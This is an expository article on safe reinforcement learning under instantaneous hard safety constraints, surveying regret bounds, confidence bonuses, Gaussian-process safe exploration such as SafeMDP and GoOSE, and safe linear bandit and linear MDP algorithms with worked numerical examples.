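# How uncertainty about later safety blocks an optimal action now, and how look-ahead exploration bonuses respond

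## Learning to act under a safety limit at every step

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A bad trial in a simulation only wastes time, but one on a road, in a power grid or at a hospital bed can do harm. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of learners that must keep within limits on harm or expense.

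The strictest of these limits applies at every step, from the first trial onward. Before taking an action, the learner has to check whether the action itself is safe and what could follow it. If the safety of a later step is uncertain, the learner may have to pass over the best action now, even when it knows for certain that the action itself is safe. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) described this problem in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* and proposed an algorithm, LSVI-NEW, that gives extra credit, or a look-ahead bonus, to states whose future safety is uncertain. Their argument builds on older ideas about value, regret and statistical confidence.

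### Episodes, policies and values

The usual mathematical model is the episodic Markov decision process, in which the learner goes through K episodes of H steps each. At step h, the learner is in a state s (for a car, its position, speed and the surrounding traffic), picks an action a and collects a reward rₕ(s,a) between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. Shi and colleagues start every episode in the same state, s₁.

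A policy π is a rule that fixes an action for every state and every step. Its V-value, Vₕ(s), is the total reward that the learner can expect from step h to the end of the episode if it is in state s and follows π. The Q-value, Qₕ(s,a), is the same quantity with the first action set to a, whatever π prescribes there. For the best policy, marked with a star, the Bellman equations link the two:

Qₕ⋆(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + Σ Pₕ(s′|s,a) · Vₕ₊₁⋆(s′)

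Vₕ⋆(s) = the largest Qₕ⋆(s,a) over all actions a

The sum runs over the next states s′. No reward follows the last step, so the value after it is zero. Given the probabilities, backward value iteration solves the equations from the last step back to the first.

For example, an agent in a two-step episode might first choose between a slow road with a reward of 0.2 and a fast road with a reward of 0.6. The slow road leads with probability 0.8 to a state where the best remaining reward is 0.9, and with probability 0.2 to one where it is 0.4. Its Q-value is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.0. The fast road always leads to a state where the best remaining reward is 0.3, so its Q-value is 0.9. The slow road is therefore the better choice, although its immediate reward is only a third as large. An error about the second step can cause a wrong choice at the first, since a learner that underestimates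 the 0.9 by a quarter will take the fast road.

### Regret

A learner that starts without the probabilities has to estimate them, and it loses reward while it does so. Regret adds up that loss over all episodes:

Regret(K) = Σ [V₁⋆(s₁) − V₁(s₁) under the policy of episode k], for k = 1 to K

Under a safety limit, V⋆ is the value of the best policy among those that are always safe. Regret therefore does not include the reward that any such policy must give up to stay safe.

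The growth of regret with K, the number of episodes, matters most. Suppose one learner's regret is 10√K and another's is K. After 100 episodes, both have lost 100, or 1 per episode. After 10,000 episodes, the first has lost 1,000, or 0.1 per episode, and this average keeps falling towards zero. The second has lost 10,000, still 1 per episode, because some fault in its method, such as never trying the best action, persists however much data it collects. Regret that grows more slowly than K is called sublinear, and proving that a learner's regret is sublinear shows that it eventually does about as well as the best policy.

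Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, cite a known result that any algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √T, where T = HK is the total number of steps. No general guarantee can therefore improve on √K growth, so researchers try to reduce the factors that multiply it. They write such results as Õ(…), which leaves out constants and logarithms. Regret can grow more slowly on easy problems. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, prove a regret bound that grows only like a power of log K on problems where chance does not affect any safe policy's total reward.

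### Optimism and the confidence bonus

A learner that always takes the action with the best average so far can get stuck on a worse action. Say route A has averaged 0.60 over 400 trips and route B 0.50 over 4 trips, but B's true average is 0.70. The learner never goes back to B, so it loses an average of 0.10 per trip from then on.

The standard solution is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner adds a bonus to each estimate, about as large as the estimate's plausible error, and takes the action with the highest sum. With a bonus of 1/√n after n trials, A scores 0.60 + 0.05 and B scores 0.50 + 0.50, so the learner tries B. Either B turns out to be good, or more trials shrink its bonus until A scores higher again. The sum is called an upper confidence bound because the true value lies below it with high probability.

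Optimism also makes regret easy to bound. Assume that every true value lies within one bonus of its estimate. The learner picks the action with the highest upper bound, which is at least the true value of the best action. The picked action's true value is at most two bonuses below that upper bound. Each trial therefore loses at most twice the bonus of the action taken, and total regret is at most twice the sum of those bonuses. For a single action, the sum of 1/√n is about 18.6 after 100 trials and about 198.5 after 10,000, so it grows roughly as √K, where K is the number of trials.

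Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend this argument to episodes with many steps for an algorithm called LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds). Their proof works backward from the last step, where nothing follows and the estimate plus the bonus is at least the true Q-value. If the inflated values at step h+1 are at least the true ones at every state, then the estimate at step h builds on values that are, if anything, too high. The bonus covers the estimate's own statistical error, so their sum is again an upper bound on the true Q-value. The bound has to hold at every state because the learner and the best policy may well pass through different states.

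### The bonus in linear form

Counting trials works only when the same state and action come up repeatedly. With very many states the learner has to carry information from one situation to another. Jin and colleagues describe each state and action by a vector φ of d known numbers, its features, with length at most 1, and assume an environment in which every Q-value is a weighted sum of those features. The learner estimates the weights w by regularised least squares. It looks for the w that minimises the squared gaps between the predictions ⟨w,φ⟩ and the observed targets (reward plus estimated value of the next state), with a small penalty λ‖w‖² that keeps the solution stable. The answer has a closed form:

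w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ · target, with Λ = λI + Σ φφᵀ

Both sums run over past episodes, and I is the identity matrix. The Gram matrix Λ is a record of which directions in feature space the data have covered, and it supplies the bonus:

bonus = β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

This bonus is β times the length of φ weighted by Λ⁻¹, where the constant β sets the confidence level. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as m, the effective number of samples in the direction of φ, so the bonus is β/√m, the same form as before.

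Suppose, for example, that there are two features, λ = 1, and the learner has seen 99 examples with features (1, 0) and none with (0, 1). Then Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The bonus is 0.1β for another example of the familiar kind and β for one of the unseen kind. An option with features (0.6, 0.8), which the learner has also never tried, gets about 0.80β because the old data cover part of it. If every state-action pair has its own coordinate, the diagonal of Λ is just the visit counts plus λ, and data about one pair don't reduce the bonus for another.

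The sum of these bonuses grows like √K because the determinant of Λ grows at most polynomially in K. Let x be the value of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ at the moment of an observation, so that the bonus is β√x. Adding φφᵀ to Λ multiplies its determinant by 1 + x. With λ = 1 and observations of length at most 1, the logarithm of the determinant rises by at most d log(1 + K) over K observations, so the sum of log(1 + x) is at most d log(1 + K). Since x never exceeds 1, it is at most 2 log(1 + x), and the sum of x is at most 2d log(1 + K). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √x is at most √K times the square root of the sum of x, which is at most √(2dK log(1 + K)). The bonuses for each step of the episode therefore sum to at most β√(2dK log(1 + K)).

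The bound on the summed x's is called the elliptical potential lemma, which *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) describes as a standard tool for linear bandits, the one-step version of the problem. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) shows that the argument cannot be substantially improved even with a single feature, because some sequences of observations push the sum that high. With β of order dH and a smaller term for random transitions, Jin and colleagues get regret of order √(d³H³T). *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) later reduced this to Hd√T for long enough runs, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

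The lemma covers only the bonuses of feature vectors that the learner observed. If the learner never tries an option or observes anything similar, that option's bonus can stay large forever. This does no harm in an ordinary optimistic learner, because a large bonus makes the learner try the option, but a safety limit can forbid the trial.

### A budget for the whole trip, or a limit at every moment

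In a constrained problem, each step has a cost c as well as a reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common constraint, which keeps the expected total cost, c₁ + c₂ + … averaged over episodes, within a budget. An instantaneous hard constraint instead requires c ≤ c̄ at every step of every episode, where c̄ is a fixed limit.

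A drive in an electric car involves both kinds of limit. The battery charge is a budget for the whole trip, so the descent can make up for a steep climb. The distance to the car ahead has to be sufficient at every moment, because a generous gap for 59 minutes does not make up for a collision in the sixtieth. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) makes the same distinction between energy use and accidents. Suppose nine steps have a cost of 0.2 each and a tenth has a cost of 0.9. The total of 2.7 is within a budget of 5 for the ten steps, but the tenth step breaks a limit of 0.5 per step. A budget in expectation is looser still, because a policy can satisfy it by staying far below the budget on nine trips and going far over it on the tenth.

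*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists one intermediate version, in which the expected cost at each step must stay under a threshold for that step. The expectation still averages over the states the policy may reach, so many harmless states can offset a rare and dangerous one. Shi and colleagues instead define a cost cₕ(s,a,s′) for each transition from s through a to s′, and they count an action as unsafe if any next state with non-zero probability would break the limit.

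An action can pass this test at its own step and still lead to a state where every action fails it. A full definition of safety therefore has to work backward through the episode, as Zuo and colleagues' does. An action is safe if its own cost is within the limit and every possible next state has a safe action. Safety is calculated in the same order as values are in value iteration. But a value is an average over the possible next states, so an outcome with a probability of one in a million hardly changes it, whereas safety depends on the worst possible next state, however unlikely it is.

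The two kinds of constraint also call for different methods. With a budget, the learner can maximise reward minus λ·c, where c is the cost and λ its weight, and raise λ whenever the total cost exceeds the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues present this Lagrangian approach as the basis of many practical algorithms. But λ rises only after an overrun, and a hard constraint allows none. They also mention that a designer can encode a hard limit as a failure state with a heavy penalty. This works for a planner that already knows the costs, but a learner that doesn't know them would have to incur the penalty to find out where it applies.

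### Pessimism about cost, optimism about reward

When costs are unknown and measurements of them are noisy, a learner under a hard limit needs a confidence bonus for cost too. It estimates the cost of an option, adds the bonus and permits the option only if the sum stays within the limit. If the bonus is wide enough, then with high probability no permitted option is unsafe. (Certainty is out of reach as long as the measurements contain noise, and the safety theorem of Shi and colleagues accordingly holds with probability 1 − p, for a p that the user chooses.)

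The learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to an option's estimated cost, as it does to estimated reward, but here the bonus discourages exploration. Suppose the cost limit is 0.5 and an option has an estimated cost of 0.40 and a bonus of 0.15. The upper bound is 0.55, so the learner has to avoid the option, even if its true cost is 0.40 and it belongs to the best policy. Uncertainty about reward leads the learner to try an option, which reduces the uncertainty, but when uncertainty about cost rules an option out, only data from other options with similar features can reduce it. Shi and colleagues call this the pessimism-optimism dilemma. Their learner therefore starts from a seed policy that is safe on prior evidence, because in the first episode it has no data to show that anything else is safe.

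The dilemma comes from requiring zero violations, a requirement that Zuo and colleagues drop. Their learner subtracts the confidence width from the estimated cost, gets 0.25 in the example above, and tries the option. If the option is unsafe, the learner finds out by breaking the limit. Zuo and colleagues add up the amounts by which the learner exceeds the limit, without letting steps below the limit offset steps above it, and prove that this total grows only like √K. The average violation per episode therefore goes to zero, which may be acceptable for a data network but hardly for a car.

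### The linear mixture model

Shi and colleagues work in a setting called the linear mixture model, in which the features describe a whole transition:

Pₕ(s′|s,a) = ⟨μₕ, φ(s,a,s′)⟩ and cₕ(s,a,s′) = ⟨γₕ, φ(s,a,s′)⟩

The feature map φ is known, and the learner has to find the weights μₕ and γₕ, which are d numbers each. Ayoub and colleagues explain the first equation as a blend of known basis models in unknown proportions. Suppose an engineer has one model of how a car moves on dry road and another for ice, and the actual surface behaves like 70 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second. If a manoeuvre ends in a skid with probability 0.01 on dry road and 0.20 on ice, the blend gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067. The same two proportions determine the probabilities for every state and action, so each trip on any stretch of road helps to estimate them. Ayoub and colleagues give queueing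 networks as a practical example, in which the unknown weights are arrival and processing rates.

The learner can estimate μₕ by predicting the next state's value rather than the state itself. It averages the features over the possible next states, weighting each by its estimated value, and regresses the value of the state that followed on this average. Ayoub and colleagues call this value-targeted regression. It produces a Gram matrix and a bonus of the form above, and its regret without a safety limit is of order d√(H³T). Estimating the costs requires a second regression with its own Gram matrix. Both regressions must use the same feature map, which is less restrictive than it looks because a designer can add coordinates that affect cost but have zero weight in the probabilities.

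Shi and colleagues give a questionable reason for preferring this mixture model to the linear Markov decision process of Jin and colleagues, whose features describe only s and a. They claim that in a linear Markov decision process any state can eventually be reached from any other, so no algorithm could avoid the unsafe ones. But Jin and colleagues' first example shows that any process with finitely many states and actions fits their definition, with one coordinate for each state-action pair, including processes in which some states are unreachable from others. A better reason to prefer the mixture model is that its features include s′, so the cost of an action can depend on where it leads.

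## 2016 to 2020: avoiding unsafe states when the outcome of each action is known

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, gave what they believe to be the first proof that a learner can explore everything it can safely reach without violating an unknown safety constraint. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes a simpler setting than the linear mixture model. The learner knows the single state each action leads to, but not which states are safe. A state s is safe if its safety value g(s) is at least a threshold τ, so g is like a cost with its sign reversed. The learner can take a noisy measurement of g at each state it visits, but it must never visit a state where g is below τ.

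### Predicting safety before a visit

The learner has to judge a state before going there, which is impossible if safety can jump arbitrarily between neighbouring states. SafeMDP therefore assumes that similar states have similar safety values, and it models g as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel k(s,s′) fixes in advance how strongly the values at two states go together. Given some measurements, the process yields an expected value μ(s) and a variance σ²(s) for every state, visited or not:

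μ(s) = vᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹y

σ²(s) = k(s,s) − vᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹v

Here y lists the measurements and ν is the variance of their noise. The vector v contains the kernel values between s and each measured state, and the matrix K contains the kernel values between each pair of measured states. If the kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors and λ equals ν, then σ(s) is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), so the linear bonus is a special case.

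If b is large enough, the true value lies between l(s) = μ(s) − bσ(s) and u(s) = μ(s) + bσ(s) with high probability. Suppose g has a prior variance of 1 everywhere, the noise variance is 0.01 and the learner has measured a value of 1.0 at one state. A close neighbour with a kernel value of 0.95 then has a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.33. A more distant state with a kernel value of 0.8 has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.61. With b = 1.4, the lower bounds are 0.48 and −0.06, so if the safety threshold is 0, the learner can certify only the closer state as safe.

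The proof uses a more cautious rule, which also assumes that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. It certifies a state s only if some state s′ already in the safe set satisfies l(s′) − L·d(s,s′) ≥ τ, where d(s,s′) is the distance between the two states. If the lower bound at s′ is 0.48 and g can change by at most 0.1 per metre, the learner can certify every state within 4.8 metres.

### Getting there and getting back

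A certified state may have no safe route out, so SafeMDP adds a state to the estimated safe set only if it passes two further tests. The learner must be able to reach the state in one step from the previous estimated safe set, and must be able to return to that set by a route, of any length, on which every state is certified. To find all states with such a return route, the algorithm starts with the previous set, adds every certified state that has an action leading into it, and repeats this with the enlarged set until no more states can be added.

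The return test creates an early form of the problem that Shi and colleagues later described, in which uncertainty about a later step blocks a safe action. Suppose a ledge below a rover is known to be safe, but the only way back up is a ramp of uncertain steepness. Because the ramp is not certified, the ledge stays outside the estimated safe set, even if the ramp is in fact gentle.

The test is also stricter than safety requires. A crater with steep walls and a flat floor fails it, although a rover could sit on the floor indefinitely without harm. The definition of Zuo and colleagues requires only that a safe action exist at every later step, so it could allow driving into the crater. But a learner in one endless run, with no new episode to put it back at the start, would then never explore anything outside the crater.

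### Growing the safe set from a seed

SafeMDP needs a seed, a set of states that are safe on prior evidence and connected by safe routes. A single safe state with an action that leads back to itself is enough. The learner then looks for expanders, which are states s in the estimated safe set where a good measurement could certify another state as safe. This requires u(s) − L·d(s,s′) ≥ τ for at least one uncertified state s′. The learner goes to the expander with the widest interval, u(s) − l(s), along the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and recalculates the set. It stops when no expander's interval is wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

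It chooses the state with the widest interval because a noisy measurement is most informative where uncertainty is greatest. For example, suppose g changes by at most 0.1 per metre and the safety threshold is 0. A state with an interval from 0.2 to 1.0 certifies states within 2 metres as safe now, and measuring it could extend that distance to 10 metres. Measuring a state with an interval from 0.5 to 0.6 could extend the distance only from 5 metres to 6. The rule does not account for travel distance, and Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that it can lead to long trips between measurements.

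Their theorem has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never visits an unsafe state. With the same probability, it certifies every state that a learner with ε-accurate knowledge of g could safely reach, after at most t* measurements. This t* is the smallest number that satisfies

t* / (b²Γ) ≥ C·N / ε²

where N is the number of states in the largest safely reachable region, C depends on the noise, and Γ is the most information that t* measurements can provide about g. Halving ε therefore raises the required number at least fourfold. The bound counts measurements only, and there are usually far more moves than measurements.

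### The test on Mars terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. A simulated rover could drive in four directions. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the safety limit at a more cautious 25 degrees, or about 47 centimetres of climb per square. Safety depended on the direction of travel, so the rover might be able to drive down a slope that it couldn't climb. The area had a hill that was too steep for the rover and a crater that it could enter but not leave.

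In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without taking an unsafe action. A version that sampled the most uncertain safe move, whether or not it was an expander, was also safe but covered only a small part of the area. A version without the return test soon got stuck. A version that ignored the safety limit eventually attempted an unsafe move at the edge of the crater, as did random exploration. Both the safety limit and the return test were therefore necessary on this map, but the comparison used only one map, with a kernel tuned to it.

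The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this run, because the interval used was much narrower than the theorem requires, with b² = 2. That puts the lower bound 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and a Gaussian variable falls below such a bound about 8 per cent of the time. The theorem requires b² = 2B + 300Γ log³(t/δ), where B limits how rough g can be. For 525 measurements and a failure probability of 5 per cent, b is nearly 500 even if Γ is only 1, and the rover would hardly have moved with an interval that wide.

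### Weighing reward against uncertain safety

SafeMDP explores for the sake of exploring and ignores reward. Wachi, Sui and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, added an unknown reward, with its own Gaussian process, and made the learner maximise a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. Their algorithm, SafeExpOpt-MDP, sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain ones, and it solves the planning problem twice. The optimistic version treats all uncertain states as safe and gives a value Ĵ for each state. The pessimistic version treats them all as unsafe and gives J̄. The learner then moves to the safe state with the highest

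J̄ + η(Ĵ − J̄)

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. The difference Ĵ − J̄ is the extra reward that could become available if the uncertain states turned out to be safe. Suppose one neighbouring state has J̄ = 3 and Ĵ = 9, and another has 5 for both. With η = 0.5, the scores are 6 and 5, so the learner moves towards the uncertain region. With η = 0.2, they are 4.2 and 5, and it stays on familiar ground.

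The term η(Ĵ − J̄) comes close to a look-ahead bonus, since it rewards a state for uncertainty about the safety of later steps. But Wachi and colleagues' theorem shows only that the calculated score approaches the same weighted mixture of the true optimistic and pessimistic values, not that the policy approaches the best safe one. They leave finite-time rates for future work.

In simulation, the method did better than SafeMDP while exploring less. On 100 random grids of 30 by 30 squares, it earned 77 per cent of the reward of an agent that knew everything and explored 7.4 per cent of the states, while SafeMDP earned 70 per cent and explored 10.6 per cent. The results varied widely between grids. On terrain around Holden Crater on Mars, the method collected a reward of 67, while an agent that knew the safety values but not the rewards collected 78 and one that knew both collected 458. Most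 of the loss came from not knowing where the reward was, so this test is of little use for judging how much uncertainty about safety reduces the reward.

### Safety first, reward afterwards

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, separated learning which states are safe from maximising reward. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the estimated safe set much as SafeMDP does, measuring both safety and reward along the way. It then fixes the set and maximises reward inside it, using the upper confidence bound on reward at each state. This order helps because uncertainty about safety no longer matters in the second stage, which only requires ordinary optimistic exploration of reward.

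The learner may spend a long time checking the safety of states it will never want to visit, so Wachi and Sui added an early-stopping rule, ES². During the first stage, the algorithm repeatedly solves an imaginary problem in which the learner may enter any state that could still be safe. It sets the reward of each uncertain state to its upper bound and that of each state certified as safe to its lower bound. If the best policy for this problem stays in the certified region from every state inside it, exploration ends.

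Suppose a rover earns at least 0.6 per step at every certified site. If no uncertain site can earn it more than 0.5, the rover can't gain by leaving the certified sites, so it doesn't matter which uncertain sites are safe. If an uncertain site on the border might earn it 0.8, more than the lower bound at any certified site, the rover keeps exploring.

ES² is cautious because it assumes that every uncertain state will turn out to be safe. A variant, P-ES², weights each state by its probability of being safe and usually stops sooner, but it has no guarantee of near-optimal reward. Wachi and Sui compared the methods on a 40-by-30 Mars grid with a random smooth reward. None of the methods took an unsafe action. The table gives their rewards as a share of the reward an agent would get if it knew the reward and safety functions from the start.

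| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

Without early stopping, SNO-MDP did worse than the 2018 method, which accounts for safety and reward together at every step. The order of the two stages makes the proof easier, but the gain in reward came from stopping the first stage early.

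### Expanding only towards a goal

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) address the same problem of wasted exploration in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. Their method, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), takes suggested decisions from any existing algorithm that ignores safety, called the oracle. It then investigates only the uncertain points that are relevant to the current suggestion.

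The oracle suggests a decision that could still be safe. If that decision is already in the estimated safe set, GoOSE carries it out. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertain points by usefulness, for example by the length of the shortest possibly safe path from each point to the suggestion. It picks the highest-ranked point that a measurement at a safe state could certify as safe. If measurements at several safe states could certify that point, it measures the state with the widest confidence interval. It repeats this until it either certifies the suggestion or rules it out at accuracy ε. If it rules the suggestion out, the oracle must suggest another decision. If all points rank equally, GoOSE chooses measurements as SafeMDP does.

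When a rover wants to reach a site beyond uncertain ground, GoOSE examines the ground in between and does not explore the opposite edge of the safe region. Turchetta and colleagues tested this with 64 pairs of starting points and goals on maps from 16 locations on Mars. GoOSE found a first safe path with 30.0 per cent of the measurements that SafeMDP needed, compared with 38.4 per cent for an adapted version of Wachi and colleagues' 2018 method. That method's travel cost was 0.7 per cent of SafeMDP's, compared with 12.7 per cent for GoOSE, but it took more than five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each iteration and is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists. GoOSE's worst-case bound on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeMDP's, because the oracle may require GoOSE to explore the whole safe region.

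### What known transitions made easy

All four methods rely on a map with one outcome per action, so checking later safety becomes a search for paths in a graph. A state needs only one certified route back, and the learner can follow that route without landing anywhere else. The learner can also reach any measurement point in the estimated safe set, so it always knows how to collect the data that might unblock an action.

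When transitions are random, the learner loses both advantages. A single possible next state whose safety is uncertain can then block an action, a case Shi and colleagues studied in 2023. The learner also can't choose its next state and can only repeat actions that might lead to the one it wants to visit. If the transition probabilities are unknown, it must also learn about them while staying within the limit.

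### Guarantees without a regret bound

None of these papers proves that regret against the best safe policy grows sublinearly in a Markov decision process. SafeMDP has no reward to maximize, and its theorem concerns the number of measurements needed to map the safe region. The theorem for SafeExpOpt-MDP concerns the algorithm's own scores. SNO-MDP has the strongest result about reward. With high probability, its policy is within a fixed tolerance of the best one on all but t* steps, where t* now includes a factor for the travel time between states. With ES², the guarantee applies from the step when exploration stops, but the tolerance is larger if exploration stops very early.

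A fixed tolerance is weaker than sublinear regret because the learner may keep losing a little reward forever. The learner is also compared only with the best policy inside the region that a learner can certify at a given accuracy. This excludes an always-safe policy that crosses a one-way drop into a valley with higher rewards, although a standard regret bound would include it.

Turchetta and colleagues prove a form of regret bound for GoOSE, but only for Bayesian optimisation, where there are no states and the learner can try any safe option at any time. In that setting, GoOSE evaluates the same suggestions as an oracle that knew a suitable safe set from the start, after at most t* additional safety measurements. If the oracle's regret is sublinear on that set, the regret from GoOSE's suggestions is too. For Markov decision processes, they prove only that GoOSE eventually finds the shortest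 safe path to a fixed goal, if such a path exists within the region it can certify as safe.

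## 2019 to 2021: regret bounds when only actions can be unsafe

Work on regret bounds under a per-step safety limit began with linear bandits. These have a single step and no states, so an action can't lead to danger later, and the learner only has to judge whether the action itself is safe. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) added an unknown safety limit to the linear bandit problem. One of its examples is managing electricity demand, where the operator wants to reduce costs but must keep the grid within its operating limits in every round.

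### Random exploration before optimisation

In their model, each action is a vector x from a convex set. Its expected loss is μᵀx, and it is safe if μᵀBx ≤ c̄. The learner knows the matrix B and the limit c̄ but not the weights μ, and it observes only the loss. Because the same weights determine loss and safety, every observed loss also helps the learner estimate which actions are safe.

The learner starts from the action x = 0, whose safety value of 0 is below the limit. The learner is also given an upper bound S on the length of μ, so every action with ‖Bx‖ ≤ c̄/S is safe whatever μ is. With a limit of 0.5 and S = 2, these are the actions for which Bx has a length of at most 0.25. The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, spends its first T′ rounds on random actions from this region, in a stage called pure exploration. After that, it considers only actions that are safe for every plausible μ and takes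 the one with the lowest plausible loss.

Safe-LUCB needs the first stage because the usual optimism argument fails when the best safe action, x⋆, is not yet permitted. Every permitted action may then look worse than x⋆ really is. To bound the resulting loss, Amani and colleagues scale x⋆ down towards zero until the learner would permit it. The fraction they have to remove is at most

2β √((Bx⋆)ᵀΛ⁻¹(Bx⋆)) / c̄

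or twice the uncertainty about the safety of x⋆, divided by the limit. The elliptical potential lemma can't bound the sum of these fractions over time, because it covers only actions that the learner took, and the learner may never take x⋆. Random exploration solves the problem by collecting data in every direction. After T′ rounds of it, the uncertainty about any action is at most of order 1/√T′.

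How long the exploration stage must last depends on the gap between the limit and the safety value of x⋆. If this gap is positive and known, a stage that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds T is enough to certify x⋆, and total regret is of order √T log T. If the gap is zero or unknown, the learner may never certify x⋆. Exploring for T′ rounds then adds about T′ to the regret, and the remaining uncertainty adds about T/√T′ over the later rounds. These two amounts are equal when T′ = T^(2/3), so total regret is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds, ignoring constants as well, exploration lasts 10,000 rounds and adds about 10,000 to the regret. The later rounds add about 0.01 each, or another 10,000 in total. By comparison, √T is 1,000.

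The better bound applies only when the gap is positive, and on a convex action set this happens only if the safety limit does not change the best achievable loss. Suppose the limit rules out the action that would otherwise be best. If x⋆ were strictly inside the limit, the learner could move slightly towards that action, remain safe and reduce its loss, because the set is convex and the loss is linear. So x⋆ must lie exactly on the limit, and the gap is zero. With a finite list of actions, which Amani and colleagues also treat, the gap can be positive even when the limit changes the best achievable loss.

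They left open whether the T^(2/3) rate could be improved. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) describes a modified algorithm with regret of order √T log T for their setting, which suggests that the slower rate came from the method rather than the problem.

### A limit on the average cost of a policy

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) avoided random exploration in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, but under a looser limit. Reward and cost have separate unknown weights, and the learner observes both with noise. In each round it chooses a policy, which gives each action a probability, and draws an action from it. The limit applies to the policy's expected cost. If one action costs 0, another costs 0.8 and the limit is 0.5, the learner may toss a coin to choose between them because the expected cost is 0.4, even though about half of its actions will then exceed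 the limit. Safe-LUCB's limit is an instantaneous hard constraint, which applies to the action actually taken. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) covers both kinds of limit, with a separate algorithm for each.

The learner starts out knowing one safe action and its cost c₀. The safety margin is Δ = c̄ − c₀. The learner uses the ordinary confidence bonus for cost but multiplies the bonus for reward by 1 + 2/Δ. With this change alone, Pacchiano and colleagues prove regret of order d√T/Δ, where d is the number of features. If the learner doesn't know c₀, it first repeats the safe action for a number of rounds proportional to log T/Δ².

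A small margin makes the problem harder, but how much harder is less clear. For N separate actions with no shared features, Pacchiano and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of order √(NT)/Δ. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(NT) or 1/Δ², whichever is larger. With four actions, a million rounds and a margin of 0.1, the upper bound is 20,000 and the lower bound is 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound shows that a small margin unavoidably adds some regret, but not that the √T term must be multiplied by 1/Δ. In their simulations with four actions, regret rose as they lowered the limit towards the cost of the safe action.

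### Separating known cost from unknown cost

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) applied the enlarged reward bonus to episodes with many steps. It uses the linear Markov decision process of Jin and colleagues, in which the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear in the features φ(s,a). The limit again applies to each action taken. For every state, the learner knows a safe action a₀(s) and its cost c₀, which must be strictly below the limit.

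SLUCB-QVI is a safe version of the LSVI-UCB algorithm. At each step, it takes the action with the highest optimistic Q-value among those it permits.

To decide which actions to permit, the learner splits each action's features into a part parallel to the features of the safe action a₀(s) and a part perpendicular to them. It knows the cost of the parallel part and estimates only the cost of the perpendicular part. Suppose the safe action has features (0.5, 0) and costs 0.1, and another action has features (0.75, 0.4). The parallel part, (0.75, 0), is 1.5 times as long as the safe action's features, so it costs exactly 0.15. If the estimated cost of the perpendicular part, (0, 0.4), is 0.20 with a bonus of 0.10, the action's pessimistic cost is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.45, and the learner permits it under a limit of 0.5.

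The safe action has no perpendicular part, so it gets no bonus. Its pessimistic cost equals its true cost, so the learner can always permit it, even in the first episode. Without the projection, the safe action would start with a bonus, which might put its pessimistic cost over the limit.

### Why a larger bonus restores optimism

The difficult case is a state where the learner is not yet permitted to take the best safe action, a⋆. The learner adds a bonus u to the estimated cost of a⋆ to get a pessimistic cost M. The true cost is at most c̄, and the estimate exceeds it by at most u, so M is at most c̄ + 2u.

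Now consider an action whose features are a mixture, with a share α from a⋆ and 1 − α from a₀. Its pessimistic cost is αM + (1 − α)c₀. The largest share that keeps this cost within the limit is

α = (c̄ − c₀) / (M − c₀) ≥ Δ / (Δ + 2u)

The mixture is permitted even though a⋆ is not. Q-values are linear in the features, so the mixture's value is the same weighted average of the values of a⋆ and a₀. All values lie between 0 and H, so mixing loses at most (1 − α)H, which is at most 2Hu/Δ. This bound is proportional to the remaining uncertainty about safety divided by the safety margin.

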